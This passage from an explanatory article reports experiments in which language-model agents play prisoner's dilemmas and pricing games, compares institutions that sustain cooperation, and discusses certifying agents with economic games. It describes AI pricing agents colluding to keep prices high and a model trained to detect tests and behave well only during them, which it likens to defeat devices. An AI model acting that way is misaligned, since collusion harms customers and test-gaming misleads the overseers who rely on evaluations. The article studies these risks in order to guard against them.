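| Three with long horizons | 36% |
| Four with long horizons | 11% |
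| Five with long horizons | 3% |

Most of these differences between sellers helped customers by making it harder for the sellers to cooperate. A difference in model size did not help customers, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. A regulator therefore can't rely on competitors' use of different models to protect customers. Adding a third seller made customers worse off.

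### Institutions instead of dispositions

If we can't count on every agent to cooperate, we can change the rules so that selfish agents gain by cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to do this. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. If a defection ends cooperation for good, a player who always cooperates can expect 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points, and one who defects at once can expect 3 + 0.8 × 1/(1 − 0.8) = 7.
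- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round but can see how their new partner behaved in the last three.
- **Mediation:** Players can let a mediator choose for them by a public rule. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players use it and defects for a player who uses it alone. Someone whose partner uses the mediator then gets 2 by using it too and at most 1 by staying out.
- **Contracts:** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a defector has to pay a cooperator 2 points, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

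The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on each other's proposals. In theory, all four methods can sustain full cooperation between selfish players, although universal defection is also stable. In practice, the results differed widely. The table shows average payoffs before and after the simulated competition between models, on a scale where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation.

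| Rules | All six models equally common | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including past partners' records | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Competition removed what little cooperation there was when the games had no repetition, mediation or contracts. When they had one of these mechanisms, the models that cooperated well earned more and became more common. Their written reasons mostly concerned their own payoffs and almost never inequity aversion.

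GPT-4o cooperated the most under the ordinary rules but did badly under the new ones. With mediation, it earned 24% on the same scale, partly because it often failed to use the mediator even when doing so was clearly its best choice. It sometimes picked actions at random to "stay unpredictable". So although GPT-4o cooperated often in the ordinary games, it was not very skilled at cooperating.

Institutions also don't fully protect a generous agent. With contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%. Gemini could earn more than it would have if everyone had cooperated because contracts move points between players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

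The poor results for reputation are a concern because agents on the internet will often deal with strangers. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, so partners gained little from a good record. Models cooperated even less when they saw more of the history.

The prompts told every model to pursue its own points, so the experiment did not directly compare the effects of institutions and dispositions. It also assumed that players could transfer points and that nobody could break a contract, whereas real agents would need someone to enforce their agreements. Each combination of models, game and rules had only three runs, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

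The same tools would work for a cartel. In the pricing game, a contract that fined the firm with the lower price could keep both firms' prices at 1.93. Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion for this reason. In their four dilemmas, everyone affected is a player, so a higher total payoff is clearly better. In other settings, whoever enforces contracts between agents has to consider anyone affected who isn't a party to them.

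### Games as safety tests

Chen and colleagues propose using economic games to test AI agents before deployment. An evaluator would have a model play many versions of a game, estimate the model's utility function from its choices, and compare the result with human data. The choice of game would depend on the agent's job. A financial adviser might have to pass a trust game, and a pricing agent a repeated game between two sellers. Developers could also retrain a model towards a chosen utility function, as Lu and colleagues did, and test it again.

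The evaluator would need access to the model but not to its code or weights. If a certified model later caused harm, the law could presume that its developer was not negligent unless someone showed otherwise. A stricter version would require insurance for high-impact systems, which would give insurers a reason to demand such tests.

The main objection is that games may not predict what agents do once deployed. Niszczota and Antoniou raise this about their own experiments, and how much people give in dictator games depends on small details of the game. The problem also appears in language models, whose scores on a test of social value orientation did not predict how they played the centipede game.

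Chen and colleagues accept that a profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour outside the games that produced it. They propose testing it on new variations and simulations of the intended use. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model version, system prompt, tools, field of use and decision-making powers, and would need renewal if any of these changed.

One study reports that Kantian training on games raised GPT-4o's score for resisting prompts designed to bypass its safety rules from 0.22 to 0.84. It also raised accuracy on part of a discrimination test from 0.72 to 0.97, but did not reduce the model's tendency to make up facts. These results show that training on games can change other behaviour, but not that a model's measured preference weights predict what it will do. To test that, researchers would have to measure many models' weights in games and compare them with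 how the models behave in use.

The measurements may also not be precise enough yet. Chen and colleagues give GPT-4o an envy weight of 0.18, while Lu and colleagues, whose team includes Chen and both coauthors, give it 0.04. A responder with the first weight would reject ultimatum offers below about 13% of the total, and one with the second would reject offers below about 4%. The estimates of GPT-4o's guilt weight, 0.67 and 0.61, agree much better.

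A developer could also train a model to recognise well-known games and play them fairly. Chen and colleagues would guard against this by keeping the test versions secret and varying their payoffs, because a model that played fairly whatever the payoffs would be easy to spot. They would treat a model that detects tests the way emissions law treats defeat devices, which make a car run cleaner during an inspection.

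Their certificate still doesn't account for the other agents. In Keppo and colleagues' market, the prices that identical sellers charged depended heavily on the number of sellers, an effect that no profile of the model alone would predict. Developers don't control who else will be in a market, so they would have to test a pricing agent against a range of likely competitors, and regulators would still have to watch prices after its release.
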